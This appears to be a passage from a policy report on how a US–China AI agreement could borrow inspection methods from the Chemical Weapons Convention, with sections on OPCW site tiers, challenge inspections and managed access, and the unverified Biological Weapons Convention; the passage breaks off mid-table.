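A Schedule 2 inspection lasts at most 96 hours unless both sides agree to extend it. Inspections of Schedule 3 and other organic-chemical plants are limited to 24 hours and require 120 hours' notice. The inspectors give the host their preliminary findings within a day and write a factual report within ten days. The host government can add comments before the report goes to the head of the OPCW.

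Other governments can request a list of Schedule 2 plants with their addresses, main activities and chemicals, but the list leaves out production capacity and quantities. An AI agreement could divide information the same way, letting a rival learn where a data center is and what kind of work it does without seeing the company's full records.

### What 200 inspections find

The OPCW inspected 200 industrial sites in 39 countries in 2025. In its annual report for 2024, the OPCW (2025) counted 5,072 sites open to inspection in 80 countries. At that rate, a site would be inspected about once every 25 years on average.

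| Tier | Sites open to inspection, end of 2024 | Inspections in 2025 | Average interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | 28 | 11 | 2.5 years |
| Schedule 2 | 229 | 49 | 4.7 years |
| Schedule 3 | 374 | 10 | 37 years |
| Other organic-chemical plants | 4,441 | 130 | 34 years |

Before the pandemic, the OPCW carried out 241 inspections a year. Members approved 210 for 2026 and 241 for 2027, which India (2025) called a return to the previous level. The OPCW (2025) budget for 2026 sets aside 33.2 million of its 82.9 million euros for verification, which includes checks on old and abandoned chemical weapons.

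In 2024 the inspectors recorded no "uncertainties", the term for unresolved doubts about compliance. But 11 of the 200 inspections raised issues that needed further attention, and after 108 inspections the inspectors recommended that the declaration include more information. Three teams arrived at plants that were listed only because of errors in the declarations. So the inspections are a useful check on the declarations. They are weaker evidence that nobody is misusing a plant, partly because inspectors took samples on only six visits.

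Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, governments report both imports and exports of Schedule 2 and 3 chemicals, so the two figures for each transfer should agree. In 2023, 567 of the 807 transfers above the reporting threshold showed a discrepancy. Serial numbers should make AI chips easier to match, but a chip registry with a similar error rate would produce so many false alarms that a smuggled shipment could easily go unnoticed.

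Routine industry inspections also aren't designed to find a weapons program that a government has left out of its declaration. Since 2014 the OPCW has raised 26 issues about Syria's declarations and resolved seven. It now thinks more than 100 sites may have been involved in Syria's program.

### Listed chemicals and flexible plants

Critics have long argued that inspections concentrate on listed chemicals, while newer processes and flexible plants get too little attention. A modern pesticide or drug factory may make a dozen products a year in the same vessels, and some of its equipment would be better suited to making a nerve agent than a large plant dedicated to one Schedule 3 chemical. Other organic-chemical plants get most of the visits, but each has only about a 3 percent chance of a visit in a given year. If each year's draw were independent, an owner who misused such a plant for ten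 years would have about a 74 percent chance of never being inspected in that time.

Part of this imbalance is deliberate, since a Schedule 2 chemical may be only a step or two from a weapon. The OPCW has also adjusted its random draw so that if inspectors have visited a site with several kinds of plant under one tier, the draw for the lower tiers counts the site as inspected. This shifts visits toward sites they have not seen. In 2024, OPCW members discussed how well the selection of organic-chemical plants was working, and whether to do more about highly active drug ingredients and "bio-mediated processes", in which enzymes or living cells make the chemicals. States have disagreed for years about whether such production counts as the "synthesis" that the treaty requires plants to declare. Visits to other organic-chemical plants fell from 137 in 2024 to 130 in 2025, and the seven visits went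 to Schedule 2 plants instead.

### Why chemical companies agreed

Perhaps surprisingly, chemical industry representatives from many countries publicly backed a treaty at a conference in Canberra in 1989. Earlier that decade, Iraq had used mustard gas and nerve agents against Iran and its own Kurdish population, after buying ingredients and equipment from Western firms. The industry did not want to be associated with chemical weapons, and it preferred one set of international rules to a growing number of national export controls.

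Chemical companies helped to test the inspection rules of the Chemical Weapons Convention before they were final. From the late 1980s, more than a dozen governments held trial inspections at chemical plants in their own countries, with officials acting as foreign inspectors. The trials showed how much of a company's records inspectors needed to see, and where trade secrets were at risk, while negotiators could still change the text. Governments signed the convention in January 1993, with an annex on protecting confidential information.

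Trade gave chemical companies another reason to support the Chemical Weapons Convention. Three years after the treaty took effect, member countries had to stop trading Schedule 2 chemicals with countries outside it. During the American debate over ratification in 1997, the main US chemical trade association estimated that its member companies could lose up to $600 million a year in exports if the US stayed out.

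Trial inspections would be easy to copy in the AI industry. An American company could let US officials play the part of a Chinese inspection team for four days and record anything they learned beyond what the inspection required. A Chinese company could do the same with its own government. Neither exercise would require an agreement or even talks between the two countries.

The trade incentive would be harder to copy, because the United States already restricts the sale of advanced chips to China for military reasons. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024), a study of five security agreements, points to another incentive. The OPCW helps its members use chemistry for peaceful purposes, and an AI agreement could similarly share safe applications of AI. That would probably attract smaller countries more than the United States or China, which already have many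 such applications.

### Tiers for data centers

Under the example agreement, a site either must be declared or is exempt from the site rule. An agreement modeled on the chemical system could add a lower tier, in which a company fills in a short form but doesn't get routine inspections. For Schedule 2 chemicals, the threshold for inspection is ten times the threshold for declaration. The following tiers apply the same ratio to chips as an illustration.

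| Size of site | Declaration | Routine inspections |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 to 10,000 high-end AI chips | Owner, address and number of chips, once a year | None |
| 10,000 to 100,000 | The above, plus the main uses of the chips | Weighted random visits |
| More than 100,000, or any site taking part in a training run above 10²⁶ operations | The above, plus each large run at least five days before it starts | At least one visit a year, plus monitoring instruments |

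The lowest tier would help address training runs split among sites just below the threshold. An owner with eleven sites of 9,000 chips each would have to list them all, and an inspector could see that they added up to 99,000 chips. An owner who left them out would be breaking the rules before any training began.

In each country, a national authority would collect the declarations, check them and escort the inspectors. Companies would then deal mostly with their own government, as chemical companies do. But that government may be helping a company cheat, so the inspectors would still need their own evidence.

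For the middle tier, suppose the two countries had 400 sites between them and enough inspectors for 100 visits a year. If 100 of the sites seemed riskier and got four times the weight of the others, each would have about a 57 percent chance of a visit that year, and each of the other 300 about 14 percent. The OPCW's industry inspections averaged 11 inspector-days each in 2024. At that rate, 100 visits would take about 1,100 inspector-days, which a few dozen people could manage.

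The weights would have to reflect different risks for data centers. A chemical plant usually needs new equipment or at least thorough cleaning before it can make something else, so inspectors can judge how easily it could be converted. A data center can switch from answering customers' questions to training a model by loading different software. Fast connections between chips, which large training runs need, and errors in earlier declarations would be better signs of risk.

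Random visits would also rarely coincide with a secret run. Even at a site with a 57 percent chance of a visit each year, inspectors would have under a 5 percent chance of arriving during a particular 29-day run. The visits would mainly be useful for checking records and instruments, so they would be of little use at a site without a trustworthy record of its computations.

### No test for a dangerous model

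An agreement could also sort companies by what their models can do. A company whose model could help a beginner make a biological weapon might go straight into the top tier, however few chips it had. That would address the main weakness of counting chips.

Chemists can support their tiers with laboratory tests. They separate a sample into its components, measure the fragments of each molecule, and compare the results with those of known substances. The OPCW tests outside laboratories every year, and at the end of 2024 it had approved 30 of them, in 25 countries, to analyze environmental samples. When Ukraine asked for help that year with a suspected chemical attack, two laboratories independently found the same tear gas in soil and in a grenade shell. The OPCW rarely uses such tests in routine inspections, but they are available when an inspector and a host disagree.

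No comparable test exists for a dangerous capability. Andersson Sundén and colleagues describe the difference as a shift from asking whether a substance is present to asking whether a capability is dangerous. A model's score depends on which tasks the testers choose, how they word their questions, and which tools they let the model use. If the model fails, it may lack the ability, the testers may not have found the right approach, or its owner may have trained it to fail. Two competent laboratories could therefore reach different results on the same model, and each government would be tempted to believe the result that suited it.

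A purpose-based ban would have the same difficulty. Governments could agree never to use AI to build biological weapons, and the wording would stay valid however the technology changed. But inspectors would still need something to look for, and a general-purpose model that can help design a vaccine may contain much of the knowledge needed for a weapon. For the example agreement, chips and operations are still the more practical basis for tiers. Capability tests could raise a company's tier when the result was clear, but they should not lower it.

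### A few companies, changing quickly

The OPCW has over 5,000 sites to choose from, so it can report that 11 inspections raised issues without outsiders being able to tell which companies were involved. Only a handful of companies train the most advanced AI models, so a report that one American developer had made a false declaration would leave readers with only a few companies to suspect.

The small number of leading AI developers also has an advantage, because inspectors could visit all of them each year instead of sampling. But those sites hold the most valuable secrets. A Chinese inspector who learned how one leading American company organized its training runs would learn something about the whole American industry. An inspector would not learn as much about the chemical industry by visiting one of 4,441 organic-chemical plants.

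AI's pace of change is a further problem. Andersson Sundén and colleagues observe that the chemical inspection rules of 1997 still largely work, whereas AI capabilities change on cycles of 6 to 24 months. The lists of controlled chemicals are also slow to change. In March 2018, attackers in the English city of Salisbury used a Novichok nerve agent, a type missing from the lists. In November 2019, members agreed to add Novichoks, and the change took effect in June 2020, 27 months after the attack. A delay that long could make an AI agreement's thresholds out of date before they applied.

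One remedy is to keep the main duties in the treaty and put the numbers in an annex that a technical committee can revise every six months. Wasil and colleagues also recommend strong technical expertise inside the governing body. A committee with equal numbers of members from each country might deadlock over a threshold change that could force one side to declare more sites than the other, so the treaty could specify a formula that updates the chip count automatically.

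### Who would do the inspecting

Bilateral treaties nearly always leave inspections to the parties' own inspectors. *Who Watches?* (Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, 2026) found this arrangement in 58 of the 61 bilateral verification mechanisms (95 percent) in the Alva Myrdal Centre's database. In multilateral treaties, international institutions did the inspecting in 47 percent of cases. A body that the treaty created did it in 26 percent, and an existing outside organization in 21 percent.

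One treaty can contain several mechanisms, so the 61 bilateral cases represent far fewer separate decisions. The United States and China might follow the bilateral tradition for AI, but they already admit OPCW teams to their chemical plants, so they could also accept a neutral inspectorate for data centers.

The inspectorate that Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose for a multilateral treaty would borrow its structure from the OPCW, especially the involvement of industry, and have three parts:

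- **A global monitoring network** would collect data on electricity grids, chip exports and the use of cloud services, along with information that companies volunteered.
- **On-site inspections** would follow up anomalies and requests from member states, and would include routine visits to top-tier sites.
- **Automatic challenge inspections** would follow certain anomalies in computing activity, so that no government would have to make an accusation.

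Chennery and colleagues suggest starting with direct government oversight of AI laboratories while states prepare an international inspectorate for the longer term. That order seems more realistic for the United States and China, because both would need national authorities anyway.

Finding inspectors would be difficult under either plan. Andersson Sundén and colleagues estimate that IAEA and OPCW inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. Paying 100 inspectors $500,000 each would cost $50 million a year. The OPCW has about that many inspectors, and its entire verification budget for 2026 is about $36 million.

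Only some inspectors would need to be leading AI researchers. Technicians could count chips, test seals and check power meters. A smaller group would have to judge whether a company's account of a training run was plausible, and those are the people companies would hire away. Borrowing staff from industry would bring in the skills, but an engineer who expected to return to one developer would be a poor choice to inspect its competitor. The OPCW also limits most staff to seven years, which Andersson Sundén and colleagues blame for a loss of expertise. They advise against a similar limit for an AI inspectorate.

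A US–China inspectorate would also need reliable funding. Deutsch (2026) reports in *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* that in November 2026 the OPCW was missing a quarter of its annual budget, mainly because the United States had not paid its full share, and that its head told staff operations would pause in December. The OPCW can share its costs among 193 members, while a US–China inspectorate would have only two, and either could stop the inspections by withholding its payment, without openly breaking the agreement. Both governments could reduce that risk by paying several years' costs in advance.

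## Can a state demand an inspection while the host keeps its secrets?

OPCW teams make routine visits only to chemical plants that governments have declared. To cover other sites, the Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member demand a "challenge inspection" of any place under another member's control. The host must admit the inspectors at short notice but can hide anything unrelated to chemical weapons. An AI agreement would need a similar right, but no state has ever used this one.

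### A challenge inspection, hour by hour

A government begins by sending a request to the OPCW's Director-General and its Executive Council of 41 member states. The request names the country, the airport or other point of entry, the type of site and the suspected violation. It must also include the information behind the suspicion, although the treaty sets no standard of proof. The government can withhold the exact location until the inspectors are about to leave.

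The Council has 12 hours to stop a request that it considers frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty. Neither of the two governments involved may vote. Stopping the request takes three-quarters of all members, or 31 votes, so an absence has the same effect as a vote for the inspection. *The Conduct of Challenge Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Tucker, 2002), a record of a workshop of 28 experts from eight countries, describes such a veto as extremely unlikely.

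The table shows the deadlines that the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX* sets for inspecting a site the host has not declared. They are in hours after the inspection team arrives in the country.

| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| 12 hours before arrival | The host learns which site the inspectors want to see |
| 12 hours after arrival | The host starts recording every vehicle that leaves the site |
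| 24 hours | Talks at the point of entry about the site's boundary end |
| 36 hours | The inspectors reach the site and start watching the exits |
| 108 hours | The inspectors go inside |
| 192 hours | The inspection ends after 84 hours, unless the host agrees to more |

Most of the delay comes from negotiating the boundary. The host can propose a larger boundary around the area the inspectors requested, and if the two sides still disagree after 72 hours at the site, the host's version stands. A larger boundary keeps the inspectors farther from sensitive buildings during the wait, and gives the host more places to hide things. While they wait, the inspectors can check departing trucks and take soil and air samples just outside the boundary, but they can't search people or private cars. Their only evidence of traffic before they arrived is the host's records, which the OPCW considered "utterly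 lacking in credibility", according to Tucker.

Five days can therefore pass between the first notice and the inspectors' entry. The wait is much shorter at declared chemical plants, where the team must arrive within 24 hours and can enter after a briefing of at most three hours.

The team includes nobody from either country, though the accusing government may send an observer. The final report has to describe how much access the host gave and record any refusal to admit the observer. The Council then decides whether a violation occurred and whether the accuser abused its right to demand an inspection. If it finds abuse, it can consider making the accuser pay some of the costs.

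### What the host may cover up

Under the treaty's managed-access rules, the host may clear papers from offices, cover equipment and log off computers. In exceptional cases it may admit only one inspector to part of a site. But a host that gives less than full access must make "every reasonable effort" to settle the inspectors' concern in another way. It might lift part of a cover or let them look into a room from the doorway.

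Under random selective access, inspectors choose a set number of rooms or buildings and the rest stay closed. In the workshop's fictional case, the host let them pick five of a laboratory's 15 rooms. If only one room contained forbidden work, they had a one in three chance of choosing it. Some participants thought the method suited identical spaces, such as a row of storage bunkers, better than a laboratory where every room has a different purpose. Several would have let the inspectors walk past all 15 rooms with the doors open before they chose.

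The host can also limit what inspectors learn from a chemical sample, much as an information barrier limits what they learn from measuring a warhead. The OPCW's software has five levels of "blinding". At the strictest level, the chemist sees only whether the sample contains a chemical from the treaty's most restricted list, not which one, and can't tell whether the machine is working properly. The software also ignores poisons that aren't on any list. The workshop's report recommends running the full analysis in front of the host instead.

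### Lessons from rehearsals

By 2002 at least eight countries had held practice challenge inspections. British officials concluded from trials at government sites that, with careful preparation, a host could allow some form of access to any building, however sensitive. They also found that hosts who seemed too helpful made the inspectors suspicious. In one British exercise, the person playing the accuser's observer had a list of secrets to collect. When the hosts confined the observer to a small room, the observer called a press conference to accuse them of concealment.

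During a trial inspection at a commercial chemical plant, the shift changed and dozens of vehicles left at once, so the inspectors could check only the large trucks and tankers. In Brazil, inspectors who spoke Spanish but not Portuguese understood about three-quarters of what they heard. Briefings at American military sites were among the worst, because officials tended to say as little as possible.

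These exercises used teams of about ten people, while a large site might need 30. They are good evidence that a host can show inspectors around and still protect its secrets, but much weaker evidence that inspectors would catch a government hiding a real weapons program.

### Why nobody has asked for one

One explanation is that governments obey the treaty because inspectors could turn up anywhere. That may be true of some, but it can't explain why governments that suspected violations didn't ask for inspections. By 2002 the United States had repeatedly accused Iran of violations, and Cuba had accused the United States over its base at Guantánamo Bay, but neither accuser asked for an inspection. In April 2018 a gas attack killed about 43 people in the Syrian town of Douma. Two years later, *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Greengarden,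 2020) still called such a request "uncharted territory". Governments had less reason to request a challenge inspection in Syria because the OPCW was already questioning the country by other means.

Political risk is an explanation that fits the record better. Workshop participants expected many countries to see a request made without private talks beforehand as a "slap in the face", but such talks could give a violator time to clear the site. The accuser would also have to decide how much of its intelligence to share with the Council, where secrets tend to leak, and could expect a retaliatory request against one of its own sites.

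The accuser might also gain nothing from requesting an inspection. A guilty host would probably refuse entry to a building full of chemical weapons, because refusing would do it less political damage than being caught. If inspectors went in and found no weapons, the host would claim innocence, though it might have just moved the evidence. Tucker adds that because challenge inspections had gone unused for years, people unrealistically expected the first one to expose a clear violation. The participants would have preferred one or two inspections a year, so that a request would no longer seem extraordinary.

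The IAEA, rather than a rival government, decides whether to request a special inspection. But the agency has rarely requested one either, and North Korea's refusal in 1993 showed that a host can turn away a neutral body too.

### When access reveals too much

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that the access a host must grant to prove compliance often also reveals its military weaknesses, and that some agreements fail for this reason even though both sides would gain from them.

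Their model has two states. One could arm in secret, and the other offers it better terms in return for restraint. A deal has to meet two conditions. The inspector must see enough to deter cheating, but must not learn so much that it would rather exploit the information than keep the deal. If we leave out the model's discount on future gains, the first condition is:

[p + d(1 − p)] × S ≥ pG − c

Here *p* is the chance that an attempt to arm secretly succeeds within one period, and *d* is the chance that monitoring catches an attempt that hasn't yet succeeded. *S* is the reward for compliance, which a cheater loses when others find out. *G* is what the host would gain by arming successfully rather than being punished, and *c* is the cost of trying.

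With invented values of *p* = 0.2, *S* = 10, *G* = 30 and *c* = 1, the right-hand side is 5 and *d* has to be at least 0.375, so the inspector needs only a 37.5 percent chance of catching each attempt. But if any access giving more than a 30 percent chance would also show the inspector how to defeat the host in a war, no level of access would satisfy both governments, and they would end up in an arms race or a war that both wanted to avoid.

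In the model, the two states could always make a deal if inspections revealed only whether a state was complying, however tempting it was to cheat. This assumes that inspections cost little and that, with enough access, they could catch any violation. The second assumption is doubtful for AI, because past computations leave no physical trace.

In the early 1930s, the British Admiralty opposed inspections partly because they would have revealed how low its stocks of war material had fallen. The naval powers did agree to limit large warships, which spies could count in the shipyards without inspections. But a host can also exaggerate the danger of inspections. Coe and Vaynman report that Soviet leaders in the 1980s came to believe their military objected to inspectors mainly to hide bureaucratic excess and incompetence.

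### Inspectors and spies in Iraq

A neutral third party could in theory resolve this conflict by seeing everything and reporting only whether the host complied. After the 1991 Gulf War, the United Nations set up a Special Commission, UNSCOM, to check that Iraq gave up its chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles. UNSCOM borrowed experts and equipment from national governments, and American intelligence services took advantage of this.

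At UNSCOM's request, the United States installed equipment to intercept coded radio messages from Iraq's security services, which were hiding evidence of weapons. Inspectors had earlier carried scanners around the country in backpacks, officials told TIME. American officials passed UNSCOM the parts about disarmament and kept the rest, according to Arms Control Today's *UN Creates New Panel to Review Iraqi Disarmament*. Newspapers reported that information from the intercepts helped Washington choose targets for air strikes in December 1998.

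Another operation had no connection with UNSCOM's task. In 1996 American technicians installed a system to send pictures from UNSCOM's cameras to its Baghdad headquarters, and hid antennas in it to pick up messages between Iraqi commanders and their units. UNSCOM didn't know about the antennas, according to a Washington Post investigation described in Springer's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime*. The former inspector Scott Ritter also claimed that nine CIA officials were on an inspection team in Iraq during a coup attempt in June 1996, but CBS News noted that he didn't offer proof for all his claims.

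Iraq's leaders had reason to worry about what inspectors would learn, because the United States was supporting efforts to overthrow Saddam Hussein. The office that hid Iraq's weapons programs was also responsible for Saddam's personal safety, so inspectors could hardly investigate the programs without learning how he was protected. Iraq had suspended the programs by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. Coe and Vaynman argue that this fear explains why, drawing on research that used captured recordings of Saddam's meetings. American officials took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons, and this misunderstanding contributed to the 2003 invasion.

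The recordings are strong evidence of what Saddam feared. But Iraq had also concealed most of its biological weapons program for years after the Gulf War, so American suspicions had some basis.

Iraq banned inspections in August 1998, and UNSCOM's staff left just before the December strikes. A UN panel later recommended using UN employees as inspectors wherever possible, instead of experts on loan. That would have made it harder to place spies on the teams, but it wouldn't have exposed antennas hidden in donated equipment.

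### Inside a suspected data center

Suppose the United States suspects that a building in China holds 12,000 undeclared AI chips. Computers in the building also process customers' bank records, store the weights of a company's best model and run classified military work.

Managed access could work well for the site rule in the example agreement. Harack and colleagues point out that an inspector who walks through a data center without instruments sees little except the layout, the equipment and how it is connected. The computers can stay logged off, and random selective access suits rows of identical cabinets far better than it suits a laboratory.

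Suppose a hall has 400 closed cabinets that can each hold 32 chips. The host declares 300 full cabinets, with 9,600 chips in total, and describes the other 100 as ordinary storage. Secretly filling 13 of those 100 would put it over the threshold of 10,000 chips. If inspectors then open 20 of the 100 at random, they have about a 96 percent chance of finding at least one of the 13, and the host keeps the other 80 closed.

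If the host won't open a hall used for military work, it could let inspectors examine the power cables and cooling pipes outside. A hall with power and cooling for only 2 megawatts can't run 10,000 H100s, which need about 10 megawatts. Harack and colleagues advise governments to avoid the problem by keeping military hardware away from AI facilities.

The chemical treaty's deadlines would be far too slow for a data center, since a host could empty the building in five days. Its exit checks wouldn't stop an employee from walking out with a model's weights on a small drive. In the United States, officials would need a separate criminal warrant for each private owner who refused entry, and a data center's building and chips often belong to different companies.

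The rule on training runs is much harder to check this way. Logging off the computers protects the bank records but hides what the chips have been doing. To work out the size of a run, inspectors might want usage records, network traffic and details of the training. Daley (2026) warns in *Proving the Negative* that such data could also show how quickly a country can mobilize its computing power, where its bottlenecks are and which sites support national security work. So the trade-off that Coe and Vaynman describe is fairly mild for counting chips but severe for checking computations.

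### Separating the answer from the secret

Daley, a professor at Western University in Canada, proposes a design requirement called "filterability". The system has to separate the answer about compliance from everything else, and the host must be able to check what the inspectors collected, kept and passed on. A promise from inspectors to ignore unrelated information is not enough. The radio interceptions in Iraq would not have met this requirement, because the United States did the filtering and Iraq couldn't check it.

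Even narrow answers can reveal something useful to a rival. A thousand yes-or-no answers amount to at most 125 bytes, far too little to contain a model's weights. But if the answers show week by week whether a company is training a large model, a rival can work out its schedule, especially with satellite images and data on hiring and electricity use. Daley therefore wants designers to test what leaks through repeated questions and when answers are combined with other sources. Researchers have measured and reduced leakage in six limited verification tasks. Whether anyone can do the same at a leading data center, against a hostile state, "remains conjecture".

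Daley also expects the two sides' fears to reinforce each other. A host that worries about leaks hands over less data, which leaves the inspector less certain and more likely to demand more access. Better AI analysis could make this worse, because a tool that finds more violations in the same data can also extract more secrets from it.

Harack and colleagues propose a neutral data center to serve as such a filter. During a training run, the host's machines would send fingerprints of the code, data and results to the inspector. Later, the host would bring the encrypted records to the neutral data center, preferably in a country that isn't closely aligned with either side. Computers there would confirm that the records matched the fingerprints, test whether the run had followed the rules, and release only the result of these checks. Both governments would inspect and monitor the facility, and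 nothing could enter or leave without the consent of both. Each government might also keep the right to wipe the facility's memory if it feared an attack.

Nobody has yet shown that such a facility could be made secure. Harack and colleagues think construction could begin immediately, but they acknowledge security problems with no publicly known solution. Experts don't yet trust any civilian AI data center to withstand a serious attack by a capable state, and this one would hold some of both countries' most valuable secrets. The facility also couldn't help with a hidden site whose machines had never produced any fingerprints.

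### Inspections without an accuser

Andersson Sundén and colleagues argue that states don't demand a challenge inspection when the suspected violator has a powerful patron, so they propose letting anomalies in computing activity trigger inspections. Both parties to the example agreement are great powers, and either might keep quiet about a suspicion to protect a trade deal.

An inspection might be triggered when a site's power use rises to the level of a large training run and no such run has been declared. It is hard to decide how sensitive the trigger should be. If monitors check 400 sites every week, they make 20,800 checks a year. A false alarm in 1 percent of them would lead to 208 needless inspections, more than all the industry inspections the OPCW carried out in 2025. Cutting that to two a year would require a false alarm rate of about one in 10,000 checks, and a trigger set high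 enough to achieve that would miss more real violations. A host that knew the trigger level could also keep its power use just below it.

Andersson Sundén and colleagues leave this calibration to future work, and automatic triggers remain untested. The triggers also wouldn't force a host to admit inspectors. But if a formula that both governments had accepted triggered several inspections a year, a host would have less reason to treat each one as an insult, and a refusal would be harder to excuse.

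## What does the unverified Biological Weapons Convention show about technology used everywhere?

The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors, so its members can't demand the inspections that the chemical treaty allows. They promise never to develop, make or keep germs and toxins except in kinds and amounts that suit peaceful work, such as producing vaccines. They also give up any weapon or equipment designed to spread them. Nearly 190 states have joined since the convention opened for signature in 1972. As with AI, the same biotechnology equipment has peaceful and military uses, and private companies use it throughout the economy.

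### A promise without checks

The convention doesn't require members to declare their laboratories or factories. A government that suspects another can ask for consultations, or complain to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto an investigation. Russia made the first formal complaint in October 2022, accusing the United States and Ukraine of weapons work in Ukrainian laboratories. Its proposal for an investigation needed nine votes and got two, its own and China's. The UN Secretary-General can investigate the suspected use of biological weapons, but not their development or production.

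Governments accepted such a weak treaty partly because they thought they were giving up little. President Nixon had ended the American program in 1969, after advisers concluded that germs were unreliable weapons and added little to a nuclear arsenal. The Soviet Union opposed inspections.

### What the Soviet Union hid

After signing the convention, the Soviet Union expanded its program. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, a network of institutes and factories that officially made medicines and vaccines. By most estimates, the whole program employed tens of thousands of people, who prepared anthrax, plague and smallpox for use as weapons. Western governments had suspicions but did not grasp the program's scale until 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of the institutes, defected to Britain. A large secret AI project might not leak quickly either. Some Soviet officials apparently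 believed that the Americans were cheating too, and without inspections neither side could show the other that it was complying.

The clearest sign of the Soviet program was an accident in April 1979, when a military plant in Sverdlovsk released anthrax spores into the air and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and the KGB confiscated hospital records. But two local pathologists kept tissue samples, which showed that the victims had inhaled the spores.

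President Yeltsin acknowledged in 1992 that the military was responsible. Two years later, a team led by the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson published a map of where the victims had been on the likely day of the release. Most had been in a narrow strip that ran about four kilometers downwind of the plant. Farther along the same line, animals had died in villages up to 50 kilometers away. The team estimated that the plant had released between a few milligrams and nearly a gram of spores.

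Material accountancy, which the IAEA uses for plutonium, can't work with quantities like these. Bacteria also multiply. Growing a gram into a tonne takes about 20 doublings, since 2²⁰ is roughly a million. At one doubling every 30 minutes, that would take ten hours if food and space were unlimited. Real production is slower, but a missing gram could still matter as much as a missing tonne. A trained AI model is similar, because one stolen copy is enough to make any number of others.

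Another case was never settled. In 1981, the United States accused the Soviet Union and its allies of spraying fungal toxins on people in Laos and Cambodia. Refugees had described a yellow substance falling from aircraft. Meselson and other scientists found that samples of this "yellow rain" were mostly pollen, and suggested that it was the droppings of wild honeybees, which sometimes leave their nests to defecate in swarms. Most laboratories that tested for the toxins found none. A UN team could not visit the sites of the alleged attacks and reached no firm conclusion. The bee explanation fits the samples well, but the United States has never withdrawn the accusation.

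After Pasechnik's defection, American and British experts toured four Biopreparat institutes in January 1991, and a Soviet team visited American sites that December. In 1992 the United States, Britain and Russia agreed on further visits, which took place in 1993 and 1994 and included plants owned by the American drug company Pfizer. The Western visitors saw production capacity and test chambers that seemed excessive for peaceful work. Their hosts had a defensive or commercial explanation for each, and the parties had not agreed on how to judge such explanations. The visits ended after the three governments failed to agree on access to military laboratories.

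### How the protocol failed

In 1995, members of the convention began negotiating a protocol that would add inspections. By spring 2001 the chairman, the Hungarian diplomat Tibor Tóth, had produced a compromise text. Under it, governments would declare their biodefense programs, their highest-security laboratories and some vaccine plants. A new organization would make randomly timed visits to declared sites and could investigate suspected violations anywhere.

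In July 2001 the Bush administration rejected the draft protocol and said that no redrafting could fix it. Its main objection was that the inspections wouldn't catch cheaters. Thousands of ordinary laboratories and factories could make biological weapons, few of them would have to be declared, and a visitor to a declared one would probably see nothing conclusive. Supporters replied that the protocol, though never meant to provide certainty, would make cheating riskier, because governments would have to keep their declarations consistent with what visitors saw. It would also at last give other members a way to follow up suspicions.

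The administration also feared that inspections would expose the secrets of American biodefense programs and drug companies. Supporters of the protocol pointed out that hosts could restrict access, much as they can under the chemical treaty. But inspectors can often check a chemical plant without examining the details of its process, whereas a drug company's most valuable property may be the microbe strain in its fermenter, which a small sample would reveal. The third American objection was that the protocol would undermine export controls on biological equipment. Supporters answered that the text left those controls in place.

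Six weeks later, The New York Times reported that the Pentagon had secretly built a small germ factory in Nevada from commercially available equipment. The Pentagon wanted to learn how easily terrorists could do the same. The factory made only harmless relatives of anthrax. The project supported the American argument that such plants are hard to detect, but it also showed why Washington might not want inspectors to examine its biodefense work.

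The failure had both technical and political causes, and better instruments would have settled only some of the disputes. A device that could reliably tell vaccine production from weapons production would have answered the main American objection, and it might also have protected company secrets if it revealed little else. It would not have settled the dispute over export controls, which several developing countries wanted to loosen and Western governments wanted to keep. Daley also attributes the failure partly to ordinary politics, but argues that the technology made the political disputes harder to resolve.

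### The convention since 2001

Since the 1980s, members have exchanged annual reports on laboratories, biodefense work, vaccine plants and unusual outbreaks. Members aren't legally required to report, and nobody checks what they submit. The Soviet Union submitted reports while running its secret program. For most of the convention's history, fewer than half of the members reported in a typical year, and the share has only recently risen to somewhat over half. A support office of about four people in Geneva collects the reports.

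In December 2022, members set up a working group to consider verification and other ways to strengthen the convention, and asked it to finish by the end of 2025. Two years later the group came close to recommending a body to review new science and another to help members with peaceful biology, but could not reach consensus. President Trump told the UN General Assembly in September 2025 that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the convention with an AI verification system. Such a system would still need data, which members have no duty to provide. In August 2026, Daley noted that the convention still lacked a standing verification regime.

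### Two properties that make checking hard

Nearly every weapons technology has some civilian use, so "dual use" alone can't explain why governments inspect uranium plants but not fermenters. In *Dual Use Deception* (2023), Vaynman and Volpe propose two properties that explain the difference.

The first property is distinguishability, or how easily an outsider can tell military use from civilian use. It depends on whether the military and civilian versions look different, whether people develop and deploy them differently, and how fast one can be turned into the other. When the uses are hard to tell apart, inspectors need to see more. The second property is integration, or how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. When it is widely used, every inspection risks exposing secrets unrelated to the agreement. A technology that is both hard to distinguish and widely used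 falls into what Vaynman and Volpe call a "dead zone", where a state needs inspections that its rival can't accept.

Military and civilian uses of a technology can become easier or harder to tell apart over time. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union discussed freezing their missile forces, but Soviet missiles and space rockets used the same boosters and launch sites, so the United States wanted to inspect both. The Soviet Union refused. Over the next few years it moved its missiles into underground silos, while its space rockets grew larger and kept using well-known launch pads. By 1971 American analysts could easily tell them apart, and the United States dropped its demand for inspections. Civilian spacecraft, however, became harder to distinguish from weapons, because by the 1970s a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also wreck it. Three rounds of talks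 on anti-satellite weapons failed.

The table applies the two properties to four technologies, including AI clusters, which are large groups of linked chips that train and run models. The entries for AI clusters combine Daley's description with the problems inspectors would face under the example agreement.

| Technology | Can outsiders tell military from civilian use? | How widely is it used? | What states agreed |
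|---|---|---|---|
| Missile silos | Yes. They look unlike space launch sites and stay in one place | Narrowly, for nuclear strikes | Limits checked by satellite, later with inspections |
| Enrichment plants | Hardly. The same centrifuges can make reactor fuel or bomb material | Narrowly, for power and weapons | IAEA inspections |
| Fermenters | Hardly. The same tank can make beer, vaccines or anthrax | Throughout civilian industry, but little in armed forces | A ban without inspections |
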